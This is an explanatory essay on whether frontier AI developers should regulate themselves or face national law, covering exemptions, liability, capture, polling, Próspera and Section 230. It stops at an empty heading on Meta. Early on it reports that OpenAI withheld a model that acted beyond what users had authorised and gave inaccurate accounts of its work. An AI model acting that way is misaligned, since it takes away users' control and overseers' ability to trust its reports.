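# Self-regulation or national law for AI developers: the arguments over regulatory exemption

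## What self-regulation and regulatory exemption mean, and the case for each side

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others. They write many of the safety rules they follow, choosing which dangers to test for, what counts as a pass, and what to do with a model that fails. This is self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry body. Some developers and their political allies have also sought regulatory exemption, which is any release from a law that would otherwise apply. Critics say the two together put the companies outside democratic control. Defenders reply that governments know too little and move too slowly to write good rules.

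Much of the dispute is over who decides whether a new model is safe enough to release. In late September 2026, OpenAI made that decision itself when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model had trouble staying within what users had authorised and telling them what kind of work it had done. Jain also described a trade-off, since a model that keeps strictly within scope may give up too easily when a task gets hard. OpenAI both set the standard and judged that the model had missed it. A defender of self-regulation can fairly say that the system worked, because the people who knew the model best stopped its release. A critic will answer that the same people could have lowered the standard.

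### From promises to licences

Public authority over an industry can range from almost none to a great deal. A voluntary commitment, at the weak end, is a public promise by a company that no authority can enforce as it would a rule. One example is the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI executives promised internal controls and outside audits instead of new federal rules.

Technical standards are a step firmer. In *Private Standards-Based Approach to AI Governance*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) defend voluntary standards that companies and other interested parties develop together in an open process. They call this approach "second-best" because, they argue, practical constraints make ideal governance unattainable.

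A self-regulatory organisation goes further. It is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. That oversight matters a great deal. A body that firms can leave at will is close to a trade association. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can permanently bar a broker from the business, and brokers have no alternative body to join.

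Under co-regulation, law sets the duty and industry helps write the detailed rules for meeting it. *Regulatory Markets* (2026), which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield first released in 2019, develops one version in which government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private regulators write the rules for reaching them. Delegated certification is a related practice, in which a regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff certify that its product meets the rules.

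In the strongest forms of regulation, a legislature writes developers' duties into law and an agency enforces them. The strictest is licensing, where a company may not release a product until the agency approves it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for binding rules like those that agencies enforce for cars, aircraft and drugs.

External auditors, people or firms outside the company who check whether its safety controls work, can be used anywhere on the range from self-regulation to national law. A company can hire one to keep a voluntary commitment, or a statute can require one. In either case, it matters who picks the auditor, who pays, and what happens after a bad report.

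Self-regulatory arrangements also change over time. According to the Cato Institute (2026), gaps in the brokers' self-regulation led Congress in 1975 to expand the SEC's authority over the industry's own regulatory bodies, and power continued to shift from the private regulator to the public one.

### What an exemption takes away, and from whom

An exemption is always from a particular law, and the kinds are easiest to tell apart by who loses a power when a company becomes exempt.

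A liability shield, which protects a company from being sued for certain harms, disadvantages the people who are injured. An antitrust waiver, which permits competitors to cooperate in ways that competition law might forbid, mainly disadvantages customers, whom that law exists to protect. AI companies have a legitimate reason to want such a waiver. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* explains that American courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to refuse to make certain products as illegal in itself. If three developers agreed not to release any model above some level of danger, their agreement might be illegal even if it made everyone safer.

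Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law in the United States, takes power from state legislatures. A federal floor lets states go further than the federal rule, while a federal ceiling does not. If Congress required one safety test a year, California could require two under a floor but only one under a ceiling. A ceiling can also block state laws even when federal law requires very little. In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, consumer advocate Laura MacCleery (2026) calls the White House's March 2026 framework mostly empty space because it would void state AI laws while telling Congress not to create a new regulator.

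Two further kinds of exemption differ mostly in breadth. A waiver lets a firm skip a named requirement, often for a limited time, while the rest of the law still applies. A special legal zone is a territory with its own rules, so a company that moves there may escape many laws at once.

Self-regulation and regulatory exemption are often discussed together, but either can exist without the other. A company can police itself while remaining subject to every ordinary law, or it can win an exemption without promising anything in return. Some proposals for "private governance" deliberately exchange one for the other, giving developers a liability shield if they join a certified private regulator. The Dispatch objects that such a scheme would reduce the courts to a backstop, used to push developers towards private regulators.

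### The argument for self-regulation

The fullest recent statement of the argument is *Governing AI Without Agencies* (Gavoor, 2026), by Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University. He expects industry bodies to become a primary means of governing AI in the United States in the near term. The magazine City Journal has presented the paper as a roadmap for technology executives. The outline that follows combines Gavoor's argument with points from other writers.

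1. The companies know the most about the technology. Much of what a regulator would need, such as training methods and test results, is either secret or in the heads of insiders, and government pay and hiring rules make those insiders hard to recruit.
2. Law is slow. Gavoor warns that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline."
3. Private rules can bend. An industry can begin with a voluntary code and move up to audits and real sanctions as it learns what works.
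4. American public institutions are in poor shape for the job. Congress is divided, AI policy changes with each president, and the states are producing a patchwork of rules. The Supreme Court has also weakened the agencies: judges, for instance, no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.
5. Heavy regulation could let China overtake the United States.
6. Regulators are open to capture by the industries they oversee.

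So rules written by industry will protect the public better than any law the country is likely to produce.

The first premise, that developers know their technology better than the government does, seems plainly true. It is a good reason to involve developers in drafting the rules, but it doesn't settle who should have the final say. Drug companies know their drugs better than the government does, and they still need its approval to sell them. Mark Thomas (2026), a Harvard law student, accepts the points about knowledge and speed, but in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, he calls for a compulsory industry body whose rules a federal agency could overturn.

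The China premise has a different problem. Serious self-regulation also delays developers, as OpenAI found when it held back its own model. If delay is the danger, that is an argument for lighter rules, whoever writes them. Self-regulation causes less delay than law only if it is more efficient or less strict, and its defenders rarely say which they mean.

Gavoor writes that firms adopt voluntary governance partly to stave off federal or state intervention. This is probably right, and it means that the quality of self-regulation depends on a credible threat of law. An exemption that removes this threat would also remove much of companies' motive to regulate themselves well, and City Journal describes Gavoor's plan as close to a "get-out-of-jail-free card." Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* adds that self-regulation can weaken the threat even without an exemption,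 by giving the appearance of accountability while reducing political support for binding rules.

Still, both Gavoor and City Journal argue for more than bare promises. Gavoor's preferred bodies would have rulebooks, audits and the power to shut violators out of the market, and the paper's subtitle includes a "federal backstop". City Journal describes a body with enforcement authority from Congress and SEC-style oversight. The best case for self-regulation is therefore for an arrangement near the middle of the range, which would go considerably further than what the companies have signed so far.

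### The argument for democratic law

The opposing argument has more to do with who is entitled to decide.

1. AI accidents create externalities, which are costs that a company's activity imposes on people who are not party to it. A firm that doesn't pay those costs will do too little to prevent them.
2. The company that judges whether a model is safe also profits from releasing it. Competition makes this worse. Thomas reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because rivals were "blazing ahead", and that OpenAI cut its testing time before release.
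3. People who bear a risk should have a say in it. They can vote for legislators, and they can't vote for a company's board.
4. A promise that no one can enforce will fail when keeping it becomes expensive.
5. Everyone else has to obey the law. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, says AI executives talk as if they operated in a legal vacuum when product liability and tort law already cover them.

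So public bodies that answer to the people at risk should decide how much risk is acceptable.

The third premise concerns who should decide which harms society accepts, so companies cannot meet it by behaving better. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits. He may well be right, since a society that allows cars accepts a great many bad things. But *Of course the government should regulate AI*, a Los Angeles Times column, asks whether Altman should be the one to strike that balance, a question that technical expertise cannot answer.

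The weak spot in the case for national law is the condition of American democracy. MacCleery's evidence includes Colorado's AI Act, which lost its duty of care and its ban on algorithmic discrimination after more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently targeted it. From fairly similar facts about American government, Gavoor concludes that AI governance will have to manage without much help from the agencies, while MacCleery concludes that the country has to rebuild its capacity to govern. Someone who expects rebuilding to take twenty years and powerful AI to arrive in three has reason to side with Gavoor for now, even while agreeing with MacCleery about what has gone wrong.

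Regulatory delay is a problem for both sides. The Los Angeles Times column points out that regulation nearly always comes after the damage. Doctors identified black lung in the mid-19th century, but federal rules on coal dust came in 1969. City Journal notes the same lag for other technologies and treats it as extra time for the industry. If, as Thomas argues, the worst AI accidents would be irreversible, neither view is very reassuring.

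### A safeguard that nobody buys

To illustrate the externality argument, suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of an accident that would do $2 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $10 million a year would cut the chance to 1%, reducing the expected damage by $20 million a year. Society would save twice what the safeguard costs, so someone should buy the safeguard.

Now suppose the developer would bear only a fifth of the damage, with the rest falling on strangers. Its own expected saving would be a fifth of $20 million, or $4 million, so it declines to spend $10 million on the safeguard. This can happen without anyone in the company being wicked or careless. The developer breaks even when it bears half the damage, because half of $20 million is the price of the safeguard.

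Even if the courts hold a firm liable for all $2 billion in damage, a firm with only $400 million in assets can pay no more than a fifth, and the other $1.6 billion goes unpaid. Thomas argues more generally that developers will discount catastrophic liability because they expect to be bankrupt after a catastrophe anyway. A liability shield has the same effect by law. A richer firm that bears 60% of the damage buys the safeguard because it saves the firm $12 million. If a shield halves the firm's exposure, the safeguard saves it only $6 million, and the firm stops buying it.

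Competition raises the threshold further. If the safeguard also delays each release, and the developer loses $5 million a year in sales to a rival, its total cost rises to $15 million. It then has to bear three-quarters of the damage before buying the safeguard makes sense. The $5 million isn't a loss to society, because the rival gains it. If every developer had to buy the safeguard, the lost sales would disappear and the threshold would fall back to half. This is the reasoning behind both compulsory rules and antitrust waivers.

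The same arithmetic can favour the other side. Suppose the government requires the safeguard, but the safeguard cuts the risk only from 2% to 1.8%. The expected saving is then $4 million, and the law wastes $6 million a year. The developer might have known this and the agency might not. So the firm has better information but the wrong incentive, and the government's incentive is nearer the right one. Most of the schemes between pure self-regulation and licensing are attempts to combine the firm's information with the government's incentive.

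Another route is to make firms pay for more of the damage they cause. The think tank CNAS (2024), which considers it unwise to rely entirely on self-regulation, has looked to tort law as a way to do this. This approach works only if money can compensate for the harm and the company is still solvent afterward.

### Who captures whom

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or its rules come to serve the industry it oversees. Each side accuses the other of inviting it.

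City Journal warns that a regulator could be captured by "the loudest voices with the deepest pockets", which in AI surely means the large developers. The risk that they would control the regulator is an odd reason to let them write the rules themselves.

A better version of the argument is that big companies sometimes welcome strict laws because small rivals can't afford to comply, and the government then enforces that barrier for them. A voluntary code has less power to keep competitors out. Thomas doubts that this matters much at the frontier, where a new model already costs billions of dollars in computing and compliance adds little to that. The worry looks more serious for smaller developers.

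An industry can also lobby for a weak regulator. According to the Los Angeles Times column, Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency magnate, urged Congress to give oversight of digital assets to an underfunded commodities agency instead of the better-funded and more sceptical SEC. The column suggests OpenAI may have had a similar aim in June 2026, when it proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal body, the main overseer of AI. Virtually every AI company belongs to a consortium run by the center's parent agency, which gives the companies access but doesn't prove regulatory capture.

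Thomas concedes that an industry-run body would risk capture too, but argues that every scheme does, including the present one, where companies lobby out of public view. That seems right, so the risk of capture by itself favours neither side. It is a reason to examine who funds, staffs and can overrule a regulator.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polling evidence on the premise about consent is fairly lopsided. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the survey firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults for their general view of safety disputes between the government and AI companies. The survey ran on 18 and 19 June 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.8 points. Of those surveyed, 49% chose "The government should generally have the final say, even if AI companies disagree," 15% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. The wording, if anything, helped the companies, because only their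 option included a reason ("since they understand the technology better than regulators"). Support for the government was nearly the same among Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%).

In the same survey, 9% of respondents thought the regulations that AI companies have proposed for themselves were primarily meant to protect the public, and 43% thought they were primarily meant to benefit the companies.

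Support remains high when the question mentions a drawback. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). A survey by Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, found that more than 70% of Americans want the government to play a role in regulating AI.

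These results don't show that the public wants a federal licensing agency. Quinnipiac's question didn't specify who would write the "independent" standards, so a supporter of a FINRA for AI could also say yes. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and 48% chose independent experts outside both government and industry, 33% a new federal agency, and 21% AI companies. Fewer people also have opinions when the questions are more specific. When Verasight asked who should judge the safety of a particular Anthropic model, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation.

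Americans seem to care about competing with China on AI, but less than they care about keeping AI under human control. The share who call competition important depends on how the question is asked. Quinnipiac found that 69% think it is important to stay ahead. An Associated Press-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), counted only those who called a goal "extremely" or "very" important for the government. Slightly under half said this about competing with China, and about 8 in 10 said it about keeping AI under human control.

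### Which government, and by what kind of legal act

"Self-regulate or be regulated" sounds like a choice between two things. The second half hides at least two more choices.

One question is which government should regulate AI. A state, the federal government, a foreign power or an international body could each claim the job, and people who agree on regulation often disagree about this. In polling from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 16% of American voters want to stop states from regulating AI, half are content for states to legislate until a federal law arrives, and another 20% would let states make their own rules with no time limit. The institute is a policy group with its own views, so its numbers deserve some caution. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports a May survey of 1,002 registered voters in which 6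 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

The argument from consent is also harder to make here, because an accident with an American model could hurt people in Kenya or Brazil, who have no vote in Congress. Their governments can respond with extraterritorial laws, which apply to conduct or companies outside the country's territory. The developer then answers to several publics, whose demands may conflict.

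The other choice is which kind of legal act to use. A statute is slow to pass and lasts until a legislature changes it. An agency can write a rule faster, but only within the powers a statute gives it, and companies can challenge the rule in court. A president can sign an executive order in a day, but a successor can revoke it just as quickly, which is why MacCleery describes the Biden administration's AI policy as written in sand. A lawsuit can rely on existing law, though it usually has to wait until someone has been hurt. The government can also refuse to buy from developers that don't meet a standard. Finally, an official can call a company and ask it to delay a release. This is the fastest method, and it may leave no public document for anyone to contest.

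Gavoor's plan uses several of these in sequence. Industry bodies write the rules first, the federal government then uses its purchasing to reward firms that follow them, and Congress may later put the rules into a statute that overrides conflicting state laws. The industry's rules would then be federal law, and states would lose some of their power to set stricter ones.

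## Attempts to leave national jurisdiction: the early internet and Próspera

Some critics of the technology industry accuse it of wanting to escape national law altogether. A few people in the industry have openly said they want this, and some have spent a lot of money pursuing it. In the 1990s, some argued that online activity has no location, so no government could claim jurisdiction over it. More recently, investors have tried to acquire territory with its own rules.

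### The claim that the internet had no territory

In February 1996, just after President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, John Perry Barlow issued *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) from Davos. Barlow was a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In an email containing an early version, titled *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration* (1996), he complained that the Act threatened people with a $250,000 penalty for swearing online.

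Barlow argued that governments get their just powers from the consent of the governed, and that internet users had never given it. He said that legal ideas such as property and identity assume physical things, and that online "there is no matter here." He also claimed that governments had no means of enforcement that users had reason to fear. Much of this is rhetoric, but Barlow conceded that users would go on accepting "your rule over our bodies." That is a large concession, because a government that can arrest people has considerable influence over what they write online.

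The Supreme Court soon struck down the Act's indecency rules under the First Amendment, so Barlow got much of what he wanted from one of the governments whose authority he had rejected. The Act also contained Section 230, which shields online platforms from many lawsuits.

The legal scholars Johnson and Post made the argument more carefully in *Law And Borders* (1996). They observed that territorial law works because location normally goes together with four other things: a government's power to control an activity, the people the activity affects, the community whose consent makes a rule legitimate, and fair notice of which rules apply. They thought the internet broke all four links. A website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium does. If Minnesota can regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans can open it, Singapore or Iraq can regulate every American site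 for the same reason.

Johnson and Post argued that no state had a better claim than any other to regulate cyberspace, so states should treat it as a separate place and defer to the rules that its users and system operators made. States already defer in a similar way to the internal rules of churches, clubs and stock exchanges.

But they said states should defer only if the online rules do not "fundamentally impinge upon the vital interests of others who never visit this new space." A discussion group can easily meet that condition, but a frontier developer would struggle to, because the accidents that worry people most would injure many who had never used a chatbot. So even the best legal argument for a self-governing internet seems to leave AI safety to ordinary governments.

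### Goldsmith's reply, and Yahoo in France

In the best-known rebuttal, *Against Cyberanarchy*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith accused the sceptics of judging internet regulation by a theory of territorial law that courts had abandoned decades earlier. Several countries can often regulate the same transaction. London reinsurers' refusal to sell certain cover to American insurers was legal in England, but the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law because the refusal had effects in the United States.

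Goldsmith also distinguished default laws from mandatory ones. Parties can contract around a default law, so it makes sense to let internet users write their own. Mandatory laws protect third parties, or people from their own choices, and parties can't waive them by private agreement. Rules against dangerous AI models would mostly be mandatory laws.

Goldsmith argues that a country like Iraq could not regulate everyone with a website, because it could enforce its laws against far fewer people than that. Tobago, for example, can pass a law that claims to bind the whole world, but it can enforce that law only against people who are present or hold assets in Tobago, people whose own courts will enforce a Tobagonian judgment, and people it can have extradited.

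Some offenders will therefore stay out of reach. A state can still act against them indirectly, by penalising local users or making local internet providers block the material. This makes evasion harder without ending it, but Goldsmith held that "regulation need not be perfect to be effective." He argued only that states could legitimately regulate the internet, and took no position on whether they would do it well.

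A French court applied the theory in 2000. An anti-racist league and a Jewish students' union had sued Yahoo because people in France could reach Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site, in breach of French law. The Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, later recounted the case in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006). Yahoo objected that no technical solution would let it comply fully. Three experts told the French court that Yahoo could identify about 70% of its users in France, and two of them thought that asking users to state their nationality would bring the figure close to 90%. Yahoo was already identifying French users to show them advertisements in French.

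The court gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo's French subsidiary had already complied "in large measure" with an earlier order. The American parent adopted a policy in early 2001 against auctioning items that glorify hateful groups, but denied that the French orders were the reason and continued to allow sales of *Mein Kampf*. It also asked an American court to declare the orders unenforceable in the United States. A trial judge agreed, on First Amendment grounds, but in 2006 the appeals court ordered the suit dismissed without settling the question. The French court had imposed no penalty by then.

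France could control Yahoo's French subsidiary but had, at most, some influence over its American parent. This is about what Goldsmith's theory predicts, and it falls short of the total victory for national law that people sometimes claim. But the parent company was hardly stateless, since it relied on American law to protect it from French law.

### Próspera

The later attempts to leave national jurisdiction began with a 2009 proposal by Paul Romer, a development economist who went on to win a Nobel prize. He suggested that rich countries build cities in poorer ones, so that the hosts could learn from how they were run. According to the Polish magazine Krytyka Polityczna, Honduras passed a law for such charter cities in early 2011 and made Romer chair of a transparency commission. He resigned the next year after learning from the press that the government had signed agreements with private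 investors without consulting the commission.

Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a hostile left-wing account, describes how the Supreme Court struck down the zones in October 2012 for violating national sovereignty. Two months later, Congress removed the four constitutional judges who had opposed them. In January 2013 it amended the constitution to create much the same zones under a new name, Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs). Juan Orlando Hernández, who led Congress at the time, later became president. An American court subsequently sentenced him to 45 years for drug trafficking, and Donald Trump pardoned him.

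Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, was the first zone to open. A company there is not automatically subject to all Honduran law. Krytyka Polityczna reports that it can choose, for example, British, American or Singaporean commercial law. One firm may pay 10% corporate tax and another 5%, and biotechnology firms can test treatments under looser rules. Disputes go to private arbitration run by retired American judges instead of the ordinary courts, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Tech-Elite verlagert Fokus von digitalen Netzwerken zu realen Siedlungen*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times.

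Asked why he was working in Próspera, a researcher cited the favourable regulations and said that insurance policies guaranteed that nobody was maiming people. Insurers can do some of a regulator's work, because they want to prevent injuries they would have to pay for. But they have this incentive only for injuries the policy covers, and only up to the sum insured, so insurance helps least with the very large accidents that dominate the debate over AI.

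Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten lists funds connected with the technology investors Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman among Próspera's backers, and adds that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced a stake through its investment arm. The founder, Erick Brimen, says the project has created more than 4,000 jobs and attracted over $150 million in foreign investment. People in the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock at first thought it was an ordinary seaside resort, but turned against it as they saw the land around them being fenced off.

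#### The repeal and the claim

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after campaigning against the zones, and Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022. La Prensa's *A cuatro años de su investidura* notes that Congress never gave the repeal the constitutional ratification that full abolition required. The Supreme Court completed the abolition in September 2024 by ruling the zones unconstitutional. El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de* (2026) reports that the judges were unanimous that the zones were unconstitutional but voted only 8 to 7 to make the ruling retroactive, which means the zones never legally existed.

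Próspera's parent company had meanwhile taken Honduras to ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, where foreign investors can bring claims directly against governments. It asked for more than $10.7 billion, mostly for expected future profits. That was about a third of Honduras's annual output and some seventy times the foreign investment that Brimen says the project attracted. The company has since cut the claim by 85%, to about $1.63 billion. An arbitration expert quoted in El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos* (2026) expects a decision in 2028 and says the company's main request is to keep operating under its old rights.

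La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* (2026) sets out the legal dispute. Brimen argues that the zone law promised a transition of at least ten years, and that Honduras's treaties protect existing investments for fifty years. He also cites a constitutional ban on retroactive laws. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a Honduran constitutional lawyer, answers that the ban concerns punishments, that the Supreme Court may annul a law from its beginning, and that nobody has expropriated the company's property. He concedes that the investors have some basis for arbitration, since the law was in force when they invested.

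The underlying disagreement is about whether a country should be able to make such a promise at all. An investor who builds a city needs rules that will outlast the next election, so a zone that voters can cancel in four years isn't worth much. Critics object to putting those rules beyond the reach of voters. Hondurans voted for a candidate who promised to end the zones, and then faced a claim for a third of their national income. The argument for honouring the promise would be stronger if Honduras had made it properly, but given how Congress treated the judges who stood in its way, the critics seem to have the better case.

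#### Under the new government

The conservative Nasry Asfura became president in January 2026, and the magazine Caras y Caretas took this to mean that the attempt to stop Próspera would fail. The record so far is more mixed. Asfura signed Honduras back up to ICSID, which Castro had left in 2024, though leaving had not stopped the pending cases. But on 21 September the state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint for treason and usurping public functions against two people linked to the zone. The lawyers allege that one of the two kept acting as a public authority after the 2024 ruling and had just sworn in the other as a "civil prosecutor" with powers over tax collection and public order.

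The company is not a party to that complaint. A day later, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026), it proposed talks, first on which rules now apply to it and then on a settlement. It also promised to attract more than $1 billion if it could reach an agreement to operate. The attorney general has said he is willing to listen but must enforce the court's ruling. Companies from the zone are still doing business, but without the legal regime that drew them there.

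Próspera has depended heavily on states, despite its reputation for escaping them. The Honduran Congress created it, its parent is a Delaware company, and its best remaining hope of getting money is a treaty between governments.

### Freedom cities and Praxis

In *The Network State* (2022), Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of Coinbase, supplied much of the theory for the newer projects. He proposes that online communities form around shared goals, buy land together and eventually found their own cities or even states. He describes this as Silicon Valley's way out of failing American institutions. An earlier scheme, which Thiel helped fund, would have put settlements on floating platforms in international waters. It faced engineering costs, unclear legal status and a shortage of people who wanted to live at sea.

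The American version would stay on US territory and under US sovereignty. During the 2024 campaign, Trump promised a competition for the ten best proposals for "freedom cities" on undeveloped federal land, and several think tanks and lobby groups took up the idea. Anselmi (2025), in *Trump's "Freedom Cities" Are a Devious Scam*, compares them to the old company towns, where the employer also owned the houses and shops. The federal government would have to grant a freedom city its exemptions, and a later government could revoke them, as happened in Honduras.

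Praxis, a company and online community, has moved furthest from its original ambition. Its chief executive, Dryden Brown, once spoke of a "crypto state" that would need a special legal environment, and the founders considered buying Greenland. On 22 September 2026, Praxis announced a site inside +Colonia, a private development on the Uruguayan coast. Brown now says that Praxis will work within existing Uruguayan law and is not currently seeking separate governance, according to 張 (2026), in *科技烏托邦主義者 為後AI時代打造新城*. He now advertises yoga and DJs. Caras y Caretas reports some disappointment among supporters of private cities, who had expected a self-governing one.

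Praxis's finances also look shaky. It has a $500 million credit line from a cryptocurrency firm, but only $25 million is committed up front. To draw on the rest, Praxis must meet conditions that include issuing a crypto token. The city needs the token to raise money, but the token will probably be worth little unless buyers expect the city to succeed.

### How far this describes frontier developers

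Altman is the obvious link between Próspera and AI developers, since he runs OpenAI and funds connected with him invested in Próspera. The investment is some evidence of what he is willing to back, but weak evidence about OpenAI, because an investor's fund holds stakes in many ventures and its choices don't bind a separate company. The Próspera businesses named in press accounts are mostly in biotechnology and cryptocurrency, and none is a frontier AI developer.

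Two proposals come closer to AI. Xcity, a private investment planned for north-western Argentina, is presented as a city based on artificial intelligence and would reportedly seek some powers of self-government, but a Chinese entrepreneur is behind it, and Caras y Caretas names no AI laboratory as a partner. OpenAI did propose "AI economic zones" in January 2025, but these would be inside the United States and were meant to speed up permits for data centres and power supply. OpenAI was asking for lighter treatment under particular laws, not trying to leave the country.

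Goldsmith's test, whether a state can reach a company's people and assets, is a better guide to the developers' position than their executives' investments. States can clearly reach both in the case of frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, where many of their most valued researchers also work. Barlow's "no matter here" is plainly wrong for a company that trains large models, because training takes buildings full of scarce chips and a power supply that a utility may need years to connect. These facilities are slow to move and easy for a government to find.

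The US government has particular leverage over offshore data centres because American companies design most of the advanced chips and US export controls restrict where those chips can go. An owner who built offshore to avoid US jurisdiction would still need US approval to obtain them. The US government has also applied export controls to AI models.

Developers also depend on customers and investors in countries that regulate them. A bank or hospital in Germany will want a supplier it can sue, and the German government can regulate the bank even if the supplier is offshore. Google's parent company and Meta also sell shares on American exchanges, which makes them subject to SEC regulation. A developer that moved to Roatán to avoid these obligations would have to give up most of its revenue and its cheapest source of capital.

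Published model weights are a partial exception. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a developer releases them, anyone with a copy can run the model in any country. Johnson and Post's description of a borderless medium fits this case fairly well. A state can still punish local misuse and pressure local hosting companies, as Goldsmith suggested. Making the activity rarer may be enough for gambling or pornography, but it is much less reassuring if a single misuse could kill a great many people. The difficulty, however, is in controlling copies after release, and the company that trained the model is still located in a country that can regulate it.

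Taken literally, the charge that technology firms want to be outside national jurisdiction fits a group of investors and founders much better than it fits the frontier developers. The developers have little reason to try, because moving offshore would be ruinously expensive and lobbying for a narrower law at home costs almost nothing by comparison.

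## Section 230 and Meta's self-regulation

Critics of AI developers cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act more often than any other exemption. It was part of the 1996 act that Barlow denounced from Davos, and for thirty years it has protected websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, grew under that protection, and from 2018 it also set up some of the most elaborate self-regulation in the industry. In 2026, juries heard what the company had privately known about harm to children. Lina Khan thinks AI developers will behave as Meta did if the government lets them regulate themselves.

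### What Congress wrote and what a court made of it

Under the central clause, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". Such a provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the material. So if a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook, unless Facebook's staff helped write the libel.

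Section 230's exceptions include federal criminal law, copyright and, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims. The statute overrides any inconsistent state law, so it is an instance of preemption as well as a liability shield.

Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a New York case, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. The court treated an online service as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because the service screened posts and advertised that it did. A publisher can be liable for a libel it didn't know about. A service that screened nothing would have looked more like a bookshop, which is liable only if it knows what it is selling. Services therefore had a good reason to stop moderating. Section 230's title in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, reflects Congress's wish to remove that reason. A second clause protects services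 that take material down in good faith.

Congress wrote the Section 230 exemption partly to encourage self-regulation, but did not make self-regulation a condition of protection. The central clause protects a site that moderates nothing as much as one that moderates carefully.

A federal appeals court soon read the clause very broadly. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a fake advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts joking about the attack, and gave the home phone number of a Seattle man, Kenneth Zeran. By the end of the month Zeran was getting an abusive call roughly every two minutes. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing. He sued AOL for negligence, arguing that it was at least a distributor, like a bookshop, and so became liable once he reported the posts.

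Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997), in *Zeran v. America Online*, held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 barred Zeran's claim. He also reasoned that a service that became liable on notice would delete whatever anyone complained about, and would avoid looking for bad material because each investigation would give it knowledge that a plaintiff could use. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that the court found a broad free-speech purpose in a law that Congress wrote to encourage screening. The statute's text mentions both aims, but it is still odd that a law meant to reward services for policing their users protected one that, on Zeran's account, had been slow to do so.

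American copyright law offers a rough test of Wilkinson's predictions, because Section 230 doesn't cover it. Since 1998, a platform that ignores a valid copyright complaint has risked paying damages. Wilkinson thought the volume of complaints could be an impossible burden, but platforms have coped with it. However, people also use false complaints to remove criticism, and platforms often comply, much as he feared.

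### What defenders and critics say it did

Defenders say the law made it possible for ordinary people to publish. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Section 230* (2025) argues from the principle that people are responsible for their own statements, and says Congress had to protect the services that carry those statements, from email to Reddit. The argument seems strongest for small sites, because a volunteer who runs a forum can't read every post or pay a lawyer to defend one, while Facebook can do both.

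The claim that Section 230 made the internet industry grow is harder to assess. American platforms came to dominate under it, but they also grew quickly in Europe, where since 2000 a host can lose its protection if it ignores notice of illegal content. The largest companies could probably have managed with narrower protection.

Critics answer that for decades the law stopped people from bringing ordinary negligence claims over what happened to them online. Zeran's claim, for example, was only that AOL had failed to act with reasonable care after he phoned. Early dismissal denies plaintiffs a chance at compensation, and it also stops them from demanding the company's internal documents, as they could if the lawsuit survived its first stage. The law therefore also kept information from the public, which mattered a great deal in Meta's case.

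### Meta sets up a court for itself

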